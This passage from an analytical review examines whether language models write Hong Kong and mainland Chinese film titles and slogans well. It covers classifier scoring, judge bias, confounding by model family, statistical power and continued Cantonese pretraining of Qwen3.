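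The denominator is the classifier's Youden's index, written as a fraction. Applying the formula to the texts written for each region and subtracting the results shows that a model's observed index is its true index multiplied by the classifier's. A model whose titles were always in the right style should therefore score about 64.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 70.0 with thinking and 68.0 without, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also scored slightly above 64. Chance may explain some of this. If each model wrote titles in both styles for all 520 test films, a gap of about six points would be roughly the largest that chance could plausibly produce. If the gap is real, the classifier sorts these models' titles more accurately than real ones, most likely because the models exaggerate the styles.

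Distributors don't always follow the regional pattern. Some Hong Kong titles are literal and some mainland ones are free. Wang and colleagues also left out films whose two Chinese titles were identical, so the regions overlap even more in practice than in their collection. A model that rewrites every title for Hong Kong and translates every title literally for the mainland will separate the regions more cleanly than the film industry does, so increases in the index above about 64 don't indicate better titles.

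Every model's slogans score far below real ones, with indices between 6 and 32 compared with roughly 79. Dividing by the classifier's own index raises the best model, Gemma-3-27B, only to about 41. Length may explain some of the gap. The real slogans, many of which come from the subtitles of video advertisements, average 47.5 characters, while the two DeepSeek slogans that Wang and colleagues print, both for China Life, have ten and eleven. If most of the models' slogans are that short, they give the classifier much less information than the texts it was trained on.

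All these comparisons assume that the classifier's error rates are the same for real texts and for every model's texts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of assumption can fail badly. Two language models marked biology answers written by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. One of these judges, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 38 on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased the false gap to 33 points. The study used biology answers rather than film titles, but the same thing could happen wherever a judge marks one model's writing more accurately than another's.

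### Do marker words earn high scores?

Wang and colleagues tested what the hidden states capture by shuffling the tokens of each text, which keeps the words but destroys the grammar. They used a simpler classifier, a logistic regression also trained on hidden states from Qwen3-8B. It still labelled the shuffled Hong Kong texts as Hong Kong texts, and for some the probability of that label rose. For many mainland texts, the probability of the mainland label fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. They conclude that the model recognises Hong Kong style by a few conspicuous words and mainland style by the structure of the whole text.

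If the scoring classifiers work in the same way, a model could get a high Hong Kong score by putting the right words into a poor title. These may be the words that appear most often in the collection. Hong Kong titles often contain 無敵 ("invincible"), 奇兵 ("wonder soldiers") and 俠 ("hero"). *King Arthur*, for example, became 王者無敵 ("King Invincible"). The most common words in Hong Kong slogans include Cantonese words, such as 嘢 ("thing") and 真係 ("really"), and 香港 ("Hong Kong").

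The models' tendency to write "Hong Kong" into their slogans is therefore a problem for the scores as well as the writing. The slogan classifier was trained on data in which 香港 was common in the Hong Kong texts, so adding it probably makes the Hong Kong label more likely without adding any local wit. The gain can't be very large, though, since fifteen of the eighteen models still scored below 60% on Hong Kong slogans.

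Another possible explanation for the shuffling results is that the classifier treats disordered Chinese as Hong Kong Chinese. Shuffled mainland texts keep all their mainland words, yet their label often flips to Hong Kong. Cantonese grammar and mixed-in English are irregular by the standards of Written Chinese, and Xiang and colleagues found that models trained on standard Chinese had more trouble predicting Cantonese sentences. If the classifier labels nearly any shuffled text as Hong Kong, the fact that shuffled Hong Kong texts keep their label is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier relies on marker words.

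If this explanation is right, clumsy Chinese could score as Hong Kong style. That would fit the results for titles, where Gemma-3-4B and the two Llamas, probably among the weaker writers of Chinese in the group, lean most strongly towards the Hong Kong label. It doesn't fit the results for slogans, where the Llamas lean furthest towards the mainland label.

Removing the suspected words and scoring the texts again would be a more direct test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Beyond Surface Cues*, using stories and news items that twelve models wrote in English, French and Chinese. They extracted cultural markers, such as dishes, festivals and place names, and trained a classifier to tell which language each marker came from. Its balanced accuracy was 99.1% on the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after the researchers also masked the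 names. Guessing would give 33.3%. Much of the apparent cultural difference came from wording and names. Masking 香港 and the brand names in the slogans would show how much of their apparent Hong Kong style comes from those words.

### Could a classifier built on Qwen favour Qwen?

Seven of the eighteen entries are Qwen models, so any advantage the classifiers gave Qwen would raise the Chinese-oriented group's average.

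A classifier can inherit leanings from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel. A reward model scores answers during post-training, and developers usually make one by training a language model on people's choices between answers. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data, then had them score one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models differed in the same way. Training on 77,000 comparisons reduced the gap but didn't close it, and Qwen-based reward models still differed from the others after 100,000.

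Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on only about two thousand examples each, without changing Qwen3-8B itself. The classifiers therefore probably depend heavily on whatever distinctions Qwen already makes between Hong Kong and mainland text. This is a reason to expect their scores to reflect how Qwen represents Hong Kong style, but not necessarily to be higher for texts written by Qwen.

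Studies of language models as judges address that second possibility directly. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families chose the better of two answers in 9,312 trials covering every pairing of families. No judge rated its own answers. A simple measure of favouritism is how much a judge prefers its own family's answers to others. Here it mostly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's the worst. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, by 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge not biased at all.

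Awuni and colleagues instead compared the same model's answers across judges, checking, for example, whether Qwen's answers scored higher with the Qwen judge than with the other three. By this measure, all four families had an advantage with their own judge, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with 7.6 for Qwen. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers warn that this does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

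Other results are less consistent. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares judges on the same family's output. It reports small advantages for Gemma (3.8 points) and Llama (2.6 points) but a 2.8-point disadvantage for Qwen. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that, after allowing for quality, GPT and Claude judges show family bias but Llama and Mistral judges do not.

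Qwen3-8B's own scores show no obvious favouritism. It has the lowest index on slogans and a middling one on titles. But this doesn't rule out favouritism, because Qwen3-8B may write slogans even worse than its score suggests. The same kind of comparison was misleading in Awuni and colleagues' data.

The better test would be to build the same classifiers on Llama and Gemma, score the same texts again, and see whether Qwen's index falls by more than the others'. A general bias towards one label would cancel out of the index. Qwen's index would be inflated only if the classifier could tell Qwen's two styles apart more easily than other models', which is plausible for familiar text. The test would take little computation, because the texts already exist and the networks to train are small.

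### Do automatic judges of culture agree with people?

Most research on this question concerns language models that score texts. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, had GPT-4o and two native speakers per country rate short stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt. GPT-4o's ratings of cultural relevance had an average correlation with the human ratings of about 0.4 for stories in English and 0.8 for stories in the countries' own languages. For the stories set in China, the correlations were 0.5 in English and 0.7 in Chinese.

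Tonga and colleagues link the weaker English results partly to disagreement among the annotators. That explanation doesn't work for China, because the two annotators' ratings of cultural relevance correlated at 0.9 in both languages. The stories in Chinese may have been easier to rank. Without added cultural material, Llama's stories in Chinese averaged 3.4 out of 10 for coherence and Qwen's averaged 8.2, whereas the two models scored almost the same in English. A judge that can detect broken Chinese would get a high correlation on stories like these even if it had little knowledge of Chinese culture.

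Other comparisons suggest that automatic judges assess language better than culture. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator marked the same 1,238 answers. They agreed closely on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On two of the other three criteria, kappa was only about 0.1, and Gemini's average marks were roughly ten times the human's. *DIWALI* (2025), on adapting texts for Indian readers, also found that model judges gave higher marks for cultural relevance than people did.

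Agreement also varies by culture. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI stories for five African communities, correlations between the judges' scores and those of Hausa representatives ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. For the AmaXhosa, most correlations were around 0.3 and none was statistically significant, although the AmaXhosa representatives agreed moderately well with one another. Automatic scores that work for mainland style may therefore not work for Hong Kong style.

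Some evidence does support automatic judges. *CURE* (2025), which tests reasoning about cultural situations, reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its automatic judge and trained annotators over 400 answers. However, the largest group of serious disagreements involved fine distinctions between subgroups of a culture, and telling Hong Kong style from mainland style requires that kind of distinction. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends treating linguistic and cultural competence as separate abilities when checking a judge.

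Wang and colleagues' classifiers have one clear advantage over these judges because they were trained on real Hong Kong and mainland texts and don't depend on a model's judgment of Hong Kong style. Human labels exist for 1,440 of the generated texts. Comparing those labels with the classifiers' labels, text by text, would give separate error rates for each of the three models that wrote the texts, as Fiedler recommends, and show whether the classifiers are more accurate on Qwen's writing than on GPT-4.1's.

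## How can the effect of language be told apart from the effect of the model?

Qwen2.5-72B differs from Llama-3-70B in much more than the amount of Chinese in its training data, so even if the classifiers measured style perfectly, any of those differences could explain why it writes better mainland titles. Statisticians call this confounding, where two possible causes vary together and a comparison can't show which one is responsible. An analyst can measure the other causes and adjust for them, or compare models that differ in only one respect.

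### What varies along with the training language?

The eighteen entries that Wang and colleagues compared come from six families:

| Family | Orientation | Entries | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | English | 2 | undisclosed |
| Llama 3 | English | 2 | 8, 70 |
| Gemma 3 | English | 3 | 4, 12, 27 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | 2 | one very large model in two modes |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Chinese | 7 | 7 to 72 |
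| SenseNova | Cantonese | 2 | undisclosed |

Size and age are the most obvious problems, since the English-oriented group includes both the small Gemma-3-4B and the old Llama 3 models. Age is hard to correct for because Wang and colleagues list knowledge cutoff dates for some models and release dates for others.

Developers also filter their data differently, and the company with more Chinese text may or may not have the better filter. They use different example answers in post-training and different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts Chinese characters into many pieces makes Chinese harder to learn. Developers differ too in ways they never publish, such as how many of their staff read Chinese and would notice a clumsy slogan.

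Some of these differences result from the choice of training language. A company that trains on a lot of Chinese has good reason to add Chinese words to its tokenizer and hire Chinese annotators. Whether to count such advantages as part of the language effect depends on the purpose of the comparison. A Hong Kong advertising agency choosing between Qwen and Llama can count them, since it will be using the whole model. A developer deciding whether to add Chinese text to its next training run needs to know the effect of the text alone.

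### Why do thousands of texts amount to about six observations?

If every entry wrote titles in both styles for all 520 test films, the comparison produced 18,720 titles. But all the Llama titles reflect the same company's decisions about data and post-training, so more of them would show more precisely how Llama writes, and little about English-oriented models in general. Similarly, someone who compared French and Italian cooking at three French restaurants and two Italian ones would still have sampled only five restaurants, even after ordering every dish.

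A formula makes this more exact. If the families in a group contribute equally, the variance of the group's average score (its expected squared error) is roughly

σ²(family) / *F* + σ²(model) / *M* + σ²(text) / *N*

Here *F*, *M* and *N* are the numbers of families, models and texts, and each σ² is the variance at that level. Testing more films increases *N* and shrinks only the last term. For mainland titles, that term would contribute an error of about 0.8 percentage points if seven English-oriented models wrote 520 titles each. But the average scores of families with the same orientation have a standard deviation of about 16 points. With three families, this leaves an error of about 9 points, which testing more films would not reduce.

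*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), a test of school mathematics in fifteen languages, included a term for model family in its analysis so that a family with many released versions would not count as many independent observations. Qwen is such a family, with seven of the nine Chinese-oriented entries.

Even counting six observations overstates the evidence, because three of the model families are English-oriented, two are Chinese-oriented and only one is Cantonese-oriented. SenseTime made that one, so no calculation on these data can separate the effect of Cantonese orientation from the effect of the developer. The families also aren't fully independent, since Meta and Alibaba, for example, both built their tokenizers on OpenAI's.

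### A mixed-effects model for the problem

A mixed-effects model is a regression for data that come in clusters, such as titles from the same model or models from the same company. It estimates an effect of interest while allowing each cluster its own baseline. For one kind of text, such as mainland titles, it could look like this:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b*₁ × Chinese + *b*₂ × Cantonese + *family* + *model* + *item*

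Success means that the classifier assigned the text to the style the researchers requested. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and analysts use them because a probability itself can't go below 0 or above 1. The terms on the right work as follows:

- *a* is the baseline, the log-odds for a typical English-oriented model and a typical film.
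- "Chinese" is 1 for a Chinese-oriented model and 0 for any other, and "Cantonese" works in the same way. *b*₁ and *b*₂ are therefore the advantages of those two orientations over the English one. They are the fixed effects, the quantities the analyst wants to know.
- *family* is how far a family such as Qwen lies above or below what its orientation predicts.
- *model* is how far one model lies above or below the rest of its family, perhaps because of its size or generation.
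- *item* is how easy a particular film is. Since every model writes titles for the same films, this term stops an awkward film from adding noise to the comparison.

The last three are random effects. The analyst assumes that the families' deviations all come from one bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width instead of estimating each deviation freely.

This assumption matters because each family has only one orientation. If the analyst gave every family a free number of its own, those six numbers could account for any difference between orientations, and *b*₁ would have no unique value. With the bell curve, the analyst can judge whether the gap between orientations is large relative to the gaps between families that share an orientation. The result will be imprecise, because six families give very little information about how wide the curve should be.

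Adding a term for the logarithm of a model's size to the equation would account for size, though not for OpenAI's and SenseTime's models, whose sizes are unknown. To separate a change of style from a general tendency towards one label, the analyst could predict whether the classifier chose the Hong Kong label and add a term for the requested region. The interaction between that term and orientation would show whether one group of models changes its style between regions more than another. Youden's index measures a similar change for a single model.

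### What have recent studies found with such methods?

Most recent studies of this kind vary the language of the test rather than the language of the training data, so they address the question only indirectly. They still give some idea of how much variation training language might explain.

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages and translated each into English. They asked whether larger models cope better with questions in the original language. Their regression gives each model family its own baseline and its own slope for size, because scores may rise faster with size in one family than in another. It also includes baselines for languages and questions. They note that omitting such terms would treat related results as independent and make the estimates look too precise.

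This analysis used only questions whose answers don't depend on the country, in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Larger models answered more of them correctly, with a coefficient of 0.430 and a 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, of 0.138 to 0.727. That interval is wide for one of the best-established effects in the field, even with so many questions, because this analysis also had only six model families. The slopes for individual families ranged from 0.079 for the Swiss Apertus models to 0.567 for Gemma, so a single correction for size would be too small for Gemma and too large for Apertus.

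The models did worse in the original languages than in English, and the study found no reliable evidence that the gap was smaller for larger models. But models that did well overall usually did well in any given language. The median correlation between the ranking of models in one language and the overall ranking was 0.95. If training language were the main influence, the rankings should differ more between languages.

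On questions about a particular region, models did 3.6 percentage points better in Chinese than in English when the questions came from mainland China, but 1.2 points worse when they came from Hong Kong. These figures average over all the models, so they don't show whether Qwen gained more from Chinese than Llama did.

#### How much is left for the combination of model and language?

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) divided the variation in seven models' scores on fifteen benchmarks, covering 63 languages, among its possible sources. Because every model was tested on many benchmarks and languages, the analysis could treat all three as crossed effects and estimate a separate contribution for each. Models are nested within families, since each model belongs to only one family. The analysis also includes interactions, such as a model doing unexpectedly well in one language.

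That interaction is where one would look for an effect of training language. A model with a lot of Hindi in its training data should do better in Hindi than its general ability and the difficulty of Hindi would predict. These are the main shares of the variance:

| Source of variation | Knowledge and understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Model and benchmark together | 13.6% | 46.3% |
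| Model and language together | 6.9% | 9.4% |

The model-and-language share corresponds to differences of about 5 percentage points. Uppadhyay and colleagues think this share almost certainly comes from the training data, though developers don't publish enough to check. Before calculating the shares, they adjusted for how many pieces a model's tokenizer splits a language's text into and how closely the model's internal representation of the language resembles that of English. Both depend partly on the training data, so the estimate may leave out part of that data's effect.

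Two features of the study limit what it can show about training languages. First, the seven models come from only four developers, and the analysis includes terms for individual models but not for model families. Second, Uppadhyay and colleagues note that their estimates are correlations and that causal claims would need controlled experiments on training.

In reasoning, a large share of the variation in scores came from the combination of model and benchmark, so a model's performance on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its performance on another. Performance on film titles and slogans may differ in the same way, so the two tasks should be analysed separately rather than averaged.

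#### Do models do better in the language their developers emphasised?

Of these studies, *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of training language. It examines a mistake that language learners also make, which is borrowing a construction from another language. An English speaker may say 我刷了我的牙, word for word "I brushed my teeth", where a native Chinese speaker would leave out "my" and say 我刷了牙. Nakai and colleagues assembled 5,583 such pairs in seven languages, each with a natural sentence and one with a borrowed construction. They checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability, after adjusting for length and word frequency.

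Of 28 English-centric models, 27 preferred the unnatural sentence about teeth, and 26 preferred a sentence about playing the cello that used 玩, the verb for playing with a toy, instead of 拉 ("pull"), which Chinese uses for bowed instruments. Both unnatural sentences are understandable, so this test comes closer to measuring style than most language tests do.

The study also included eleven models whose developers had emphasised another language, such as Japanese, French or Chinese. For these, Nakai and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

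preference for the natural sentence = *language* + *b* × focus + *model* + *model and language* + *item*

"Focus" is 1 when the test is in the language the developer emphasised and 0 otherwise. Because each model takes the test in several languages, its general quality goes into the *model* term. A positive *b* therefore means that models do better in their focus language than their results elsewhere would predict. It was positive, with a *p*-value of about 3 in 10 billion. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

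The failure rates better show the size of the effect. The three Japanese-focused models preferred the unnatural Japanese sentence in 38% to 44% of pairs, while the other eight did so in 58% to 74%. This is good evidence that training on more Japanese helps. But Google's English-centric Gemma 4 models, before post-training, failed in only 43% to 47% of the Japanese pairs. In Chinese, they failed in 31% to 37% of pairs, compared with 41.2% for Chinese Llama 2, the one Chinese-focused model. A language focus improved a model's results in that language relative to its results in others, but a better model without that focus could make up most or all of the difference.

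This result may not mean that general quality matters more than language, because nobody outside Google knows how much Chinese text Gemma 4 was trained on. Nakai and colleagues didn't know how much of the focused models' training data was in each language either, so "focus", like "orientation", is a label rather than a measurement.

The tiny *p*-value probably also overstates the certainty. The analysis has no term for model family, so it counts two sizes of the same Japanese model as separate evidence. It used about 59 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), which is much closer to the number of model-language combinations than to the number of developers.

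Another result suggests that training language has an effect across developers. English-centric models from different companies tended to do badly on the same sentence pairs, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84 between them, compared with only 0.36 to 0.64 between them and models focused on other languages. If mistakes were mostly peculiar to each model, models from different companies with similar language mixes shouldn't make such similar mistakes.

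Post-training raised the smallest Gemma 4 model's failure rate in Chinese from 31.1% to 61.6%, but hardly changed EuroLLM-9B's. Gemma probably didn't lose its ability in Chinese, because its failure rate in English also rose, from 5.7% to 45.4%. Models tuned for chat can assign strange probabilities to isolated sentences. In a comparison that mixed pretrained and post-trained models, a change this large could easily hide an effect of language or be mistaken for one.

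#### What if the language shares are known?

A few developers publish the share of English in their training data, which is better evidence than a label. Enevoldsen and colleagues included several of their families and compared how much better each did on mathematics in English than in other languages:

| Family | English in the pretraining data | English advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 40% | −20.7 |
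| EuroLLM | 50% | 7.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 90% | 41.7 |
| OLMo 3 | 90% | 25.0 |

The order is what we would expect if training language mattered, but Enevoldsen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because the families also differ in post-training and age. Their results support this caution. The largest Apertus model solved only 23% of the English problems, compared with the 75% expected from its size and language, so the family's negative figure partly reflects this unusually low English score. The English advantage also fell by about 17 points between the second and third generations of OLMo, although English made up about 90% of the training data in both.

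The study also found that the gap between languages with a lot of web text and those with little was smaller for larger models. If writing style follows the same pattern, an effect of training language should be easiest to find in small models. This makes it harder to attribute the low scores of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B on mainland titles to their size alone.

### A re-analysis of the film titles and slogans

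The figures that follow are new arithmetic on the published scores and not results that Wang and colleagues reported. The first step is to average the target-style scores within each orientation and calculate how much of the variance between the eighteen entries goes with orientation:

| Text requested | English-oriented | Chinese-oriented | Cantonese-oriented | Variance that goes with orientation |
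|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong titles | 81.9 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 6% |
| Mainland titles | 56.9 | 72.5 | 57.4 | 23% |
| Hong Kong slogans | 56.5 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 14% |
| Mainland slogans | 62.9 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 5% |

Randomly assigned group labels would explain about 12% of the variance on average, given three groups and eighteen independent entries. Two of the four figures are below that and one is just above it. On Hong Kong slogans, the English-oriented group did best and the Cantonese-oriented group worst, the reverse of the order expected if training language helped.

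Only mainland titles show a large gap, with Chinese-oriented models 15.6 points ahead of English-oriented ones. Training on more mainland text should produce a lead on mainland titles but not on Hong Kong ones. However, Gemma-3-4B and the two Llamas could produce the same pattern by themselves, because their titles lean strongly towards the Hong Kong label.

#### Is the gap on mainland titles larger than chance would produce?

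An analysis of variance computes *F*, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. *F* is around 1 when the groups differ no more than they would by chance. If all eighteen entries count as independent, the result for mainland titles is *F*(2,15) = 2.2, with a *p*-value of about 0.15, where 2 and 15 are the degrees of freedom between and within groups.

That calculation overstates the evidence because it counts the seven Qwen models as seven separate observations about Chinese. A fairer test compares the differences between orientations with the variation between families that have the same orientation. This gives *F*(2,3) = 1.06, with a *p*-value of about 0.45, and *F* would have to be at least 9.55 to be significant. If the variation between families stayed the same, the gaps between orientations would have to be about three times as large, with Chinese-oriented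 models leading by about 47 points instead of 16.

The *p*-value of 0.15 is also weaker evidence than it looks because mainland titles had the largest gap of the four kinds of text. If the four were independent, at least one would have a *p*-value that low about half the time by chance.

About 23% of the variation in mainland titles lies between orientations, 32% between families with the same orientation, and 45% between models in the same family. This fits Wang and colleagues' description of the differences as "largely model-specific", at least for these eighteen entries. But three quarters of the variation within families comes from Gemma, because its smallest model scored far below the other two.

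Gemma-3-4B and the two Llamas produce most of the gap. Without them, the English-oriented average rises from 56.9 to 74.0, slightly above the Chinese-oriented average. This shows where the gap comes from, but it isn't a fair test, because these three were chosen for their low scores. Removing the three weakest Chinese-oriented models as well would raise that group's average to 77.6 and put it ahead again. An analyst who wanted to exclude small or old models would need to set the rule before looking at the scores.

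Using Youden's index instead removes the general lean towards one label. On titles, the index averages 38.7 for the English-oriented models, 54.2 for the Chinese-oriented ones and 34.0 for the Cantonese-oriented ones. The Chinese-oriented models still score about 15 points higher than the English-oriented ones, but the test against families gives *F*(2,3) = 0.63, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

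#### Do models of similar size differ?

Comparing models of similar size removes one of the main confounders. These are their indices on titles:

| Approximate size | English-oriented | Chinese-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | Llama-3-8B: 10.8 | Qwen2.5-7B: 29.8; Qwen3-8B: 47.1 |
| 12–14 billion | Gemma-3-12B: 51.8 | Qwen2.5-14B: 40.5; Qwen3-14B: 55.2 |
| 27–32 billion | Gemma-3-27B: 50.2 | Qwen2.5-32B: 61.0; Qwen3-32B: 52.3 |
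| 70–72 billion | Llama-3-70B: 22.7 | Qwen2.5-72B: 63.7 |
| Flagship models | GPT-4.1: 66.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 68.0 |

The last row pairs models by their position in each company's range because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1. Those two models score almost the same, as do Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B scores between the two Qwen models closest to it in size. The large differences are all in comparisons with Llama.

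The 41-point gap between Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B is the best evidence for a language effect in this comparison. The models are almost the same size, and their developers used similar amounts of text. Alibaba announced Qwen2.5 in September 2024, only five months after Llama 3, so age is a weaker explanation than it is for Qwen3. Llama 3 also has the best-documented shortage of non-English text of all the families.

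But this still compares one company with another. Meta may have given Chinese little attention in post-training as well as in pretraining, and the scores can't show which mattered more. Even with the same developer and label, the index rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 by 17 points at the smallest size and 15 at the next, but fell by 9 at 32 billion parameters.

### What would it take to detect an effect?

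When a test finds no significant difference, there may be none, or the test may have been too weak to detect one. A confidence interval helps distinguish these cases by giving the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If each family counts once, Chinese-oriented families lead English-oriented ones by about 18 points on mainland titles, with a 95% interval from 28 points behind to 63 points ahead. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

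Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Suppose that Chinese training added 15 points to mainland titles, and that families varied as much as they do here. A comparison of three families with two would reach significance only about 12% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take nearly twenty families in each group. The first half of Wang and colleagues' verdict on training language, "inconclusive", is therefore well supported. The scores do not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a Hong Kong distributor or a mainland advertiser.

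A researcher is unlikely to find forty suitable families, but choosing models more carefully would reduce the number needed. If matching models by size and age halved the variation between families, about six families per group would be enough to detect the same effect. The researcher could add more Chinese developers, such as those behind Tele-FLM and YAYI 2, and test only one or two models from each. Adding more sizes of Qwen would help much less. Enevoldsen and colleagues arranged their models in a grid of families and sizes, and the same design would let the researcher estimate the effect of size within each family. Including each model before and after post-training would help show when any advantage appears. Where developers publish the share of Chinese in their data, the researcher should use that figure instead of the label.

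As with the focus variable, the researcher could also have every model write film titles for several audiences: Japan, Korea, Hong Kong and the mainland, each in the local language. A generally better model would do better for all of them. If Chinese-oriented models were ahead only on the Chinese titles, general quality would be a poor explanation for their lead. Even a modest number of model families could show this, because each model's Chinese titles would be compared with its own Japanese and Korean ones.

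Comparing more model families isn't really an option for Cantonese. Wang and colleagues note that models with explicit support for it are still rare and mostly come from SenseTime. To learn how Cantonese text affects a model's writing, a researcher would have to train a single model further on Cantonese and compare its writing before and after.

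## What happens when an existing model is given more Cantonese or Japanese text?

Developers who want a Cantonese or Japanese model usually take an existing model, such as Qwen or Llama, and train it further on new raw text, a step called continued pretraining. The models before and after this step have the same size, design and original data, so none of these can explain a difference between them. In a mixed-effects model, the family and model terms would cancel out of this comparison.

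Other factors can also affect the results. New training can overwrite older knowledge, which researchers call forgetting, so a model's score may fall even though it has learned something. The subject and quality of the new text matter as well as its language. For example, a model that improves after training on Hong Kong news in Written Chinese has learned about Hong Kong, but not Cantonese. Many developers then add their own post-training, which can help or harm performance.

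The comparison shows what extra Cantonese text does for a model that already reads Chinese well, but not what would have happened if Cantonese had been its main training language from the start.

### Qwen3 with more Hong Kong text

In the best-documented Cantonese case, *CantoneseLLM v2* (September 2026), Cheng, Cheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models (models that have not had post-training) and tested them after every stage. One has 8 billion parameters. The other, 30B-A3B, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

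The new text came to 784 million tokens, and Qwen3 had originally been trained on about 46,000 times that amount. Only 5.4% of the new text came from Cantonese web pages, compared with 27.5% from web pages in Written Chinese. Another 17.1% was web fiction, some of it in Cantonese, and 12.5% came from encyclopaedias. The researchers also included 20.9% English text to limit forgetting.

The share of Cantonese was small because they could find little usable text. In thirteen years of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, they found 477,298 different Cantonese documents, and only 31,505 passed their quality checks. Hong Kong news is almost all in Written Chinese, so they had Google's Gemini write 28,478 Cantonese commentaries on it, which they added to the new text. Gemini wrote these in the voices of invented people, such as a magician who complains about employers who default on pension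 payments. About two thirds of the invented people restored old things for a living.

Cheng and colleagues tested the models on the multiple-choice questions of *HKCanto-Eval*, the benchmark of Cantonese and Hong Kong culture. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after continued pretraining, with no post-training in either case:

| Questions | 8B before | 8B after | 30B before | 30B after |
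|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong culture | 61.1 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Cantonese language | 30.0 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| Academic and professional | 76.4 | 77.5 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| General knowledge, in Cantonese | 71.0 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| General knowledge, in English | 76.8 | 75.9 | 81.3 | 80.8 |

Both models gained most on Hong Kong culture and the Cantonese language, while their general knowledge scores fell slightly. If further training simply made a model better, all five scores should have risen, so this is good evidence that the content of the new text made the difference.

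These scores are based on a small number of questions, though. The published figures imply that there were 252 questions on culture, and that after training the 8B model answered 13 more of them correctly and the 30B model 6 more. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 8B model for ten steps fewer and ten steps more, out of about 530, it gained 9 and 16 questions respectively. Differences of a few questions therefore mean little. The direction of the change is more reliable, because the 30B model's cultural score rose in all eight of its training runs.

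Those eight runs differed in learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At higher rates, the model fitted the new text more closely, but its cultural score barely improved further and its general knowledge declined. Raising the learning rate while repeating the same small collection is evidently no substitute for more text.

On culture questions, the extra text helped about as much as the larger size. The 8B model with the new text answered 167 correctly, and the 30B model without it answered 166. The same 30B model did better in the other four categories.

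### What happened to the gain in later training?

Cheng and colleagues first turned their base models into assistants without any training, by arithmetic on the models' weights (their parameters):

merged model = base model with new text + (Qwen's assistant − Qwen's base model)

The part in brackets is everything that Alibaba's post-training changed. Adding it back makes for a fair comparison, because the merged model and Qwen's own assistant then share the same post-training and differ mainly in the new text. Cheng and colleagues went on to train the merged models in three more stages. These are the scores on Hong Kong culture:

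| Version | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own assistant | 57.94 | 68.65 |
| New text, then the merge | 66.67 | 70.24 |
| After training on example answers | 47.62 | 69.05 |
| After training on preferred answers | 59.52 | 67.86 |
| After reinforcement learning | 58.33 | 65.06 |

With the merge, the 8B model answered 22 more questions correctly than Qwen's assistant. The 30B model answered only 4 more, which could easily be chance, and its average over all five categories fell from 76.30 to 74.36.

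The larger model probably gained less because it had less left to learn. Before the additional training, it already predicted the new text better than the 8B model did. That would fit the idea that local text matters most for small models, but a comparison of two models can't establish it, especially as they differ in design and learning rate as well as size.

The three later stages erased nearly all of the 8B model's advantage. It finished one question ahead of Qwen's own assistant, and the 30B model finished behind. Yet the models had not necessarily lost the knowledge of Hong Kong they had gained. Cheng and colleagues had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's example answers to keep it able to answer without reasoning first. It then skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of its responses to a large set of prompts. The 30B model instead repeated its reasoning on about a quarter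 of the benchmark questions until it reached the length limit, sometimes after it had found the right answer.

Training on preferred answers repaired some of this, but it also led the models to add an introduction to their answers, because the researchers had favoured longer ones. The benchmark requires a single letter, and its software checks for that letter at the start. The share of answers that were just a letter fell from 99% after the merge to 10%. Cheng and colleagues therefore believe that the scores from the last two stages understate the models' knowledge by an unknown amount.

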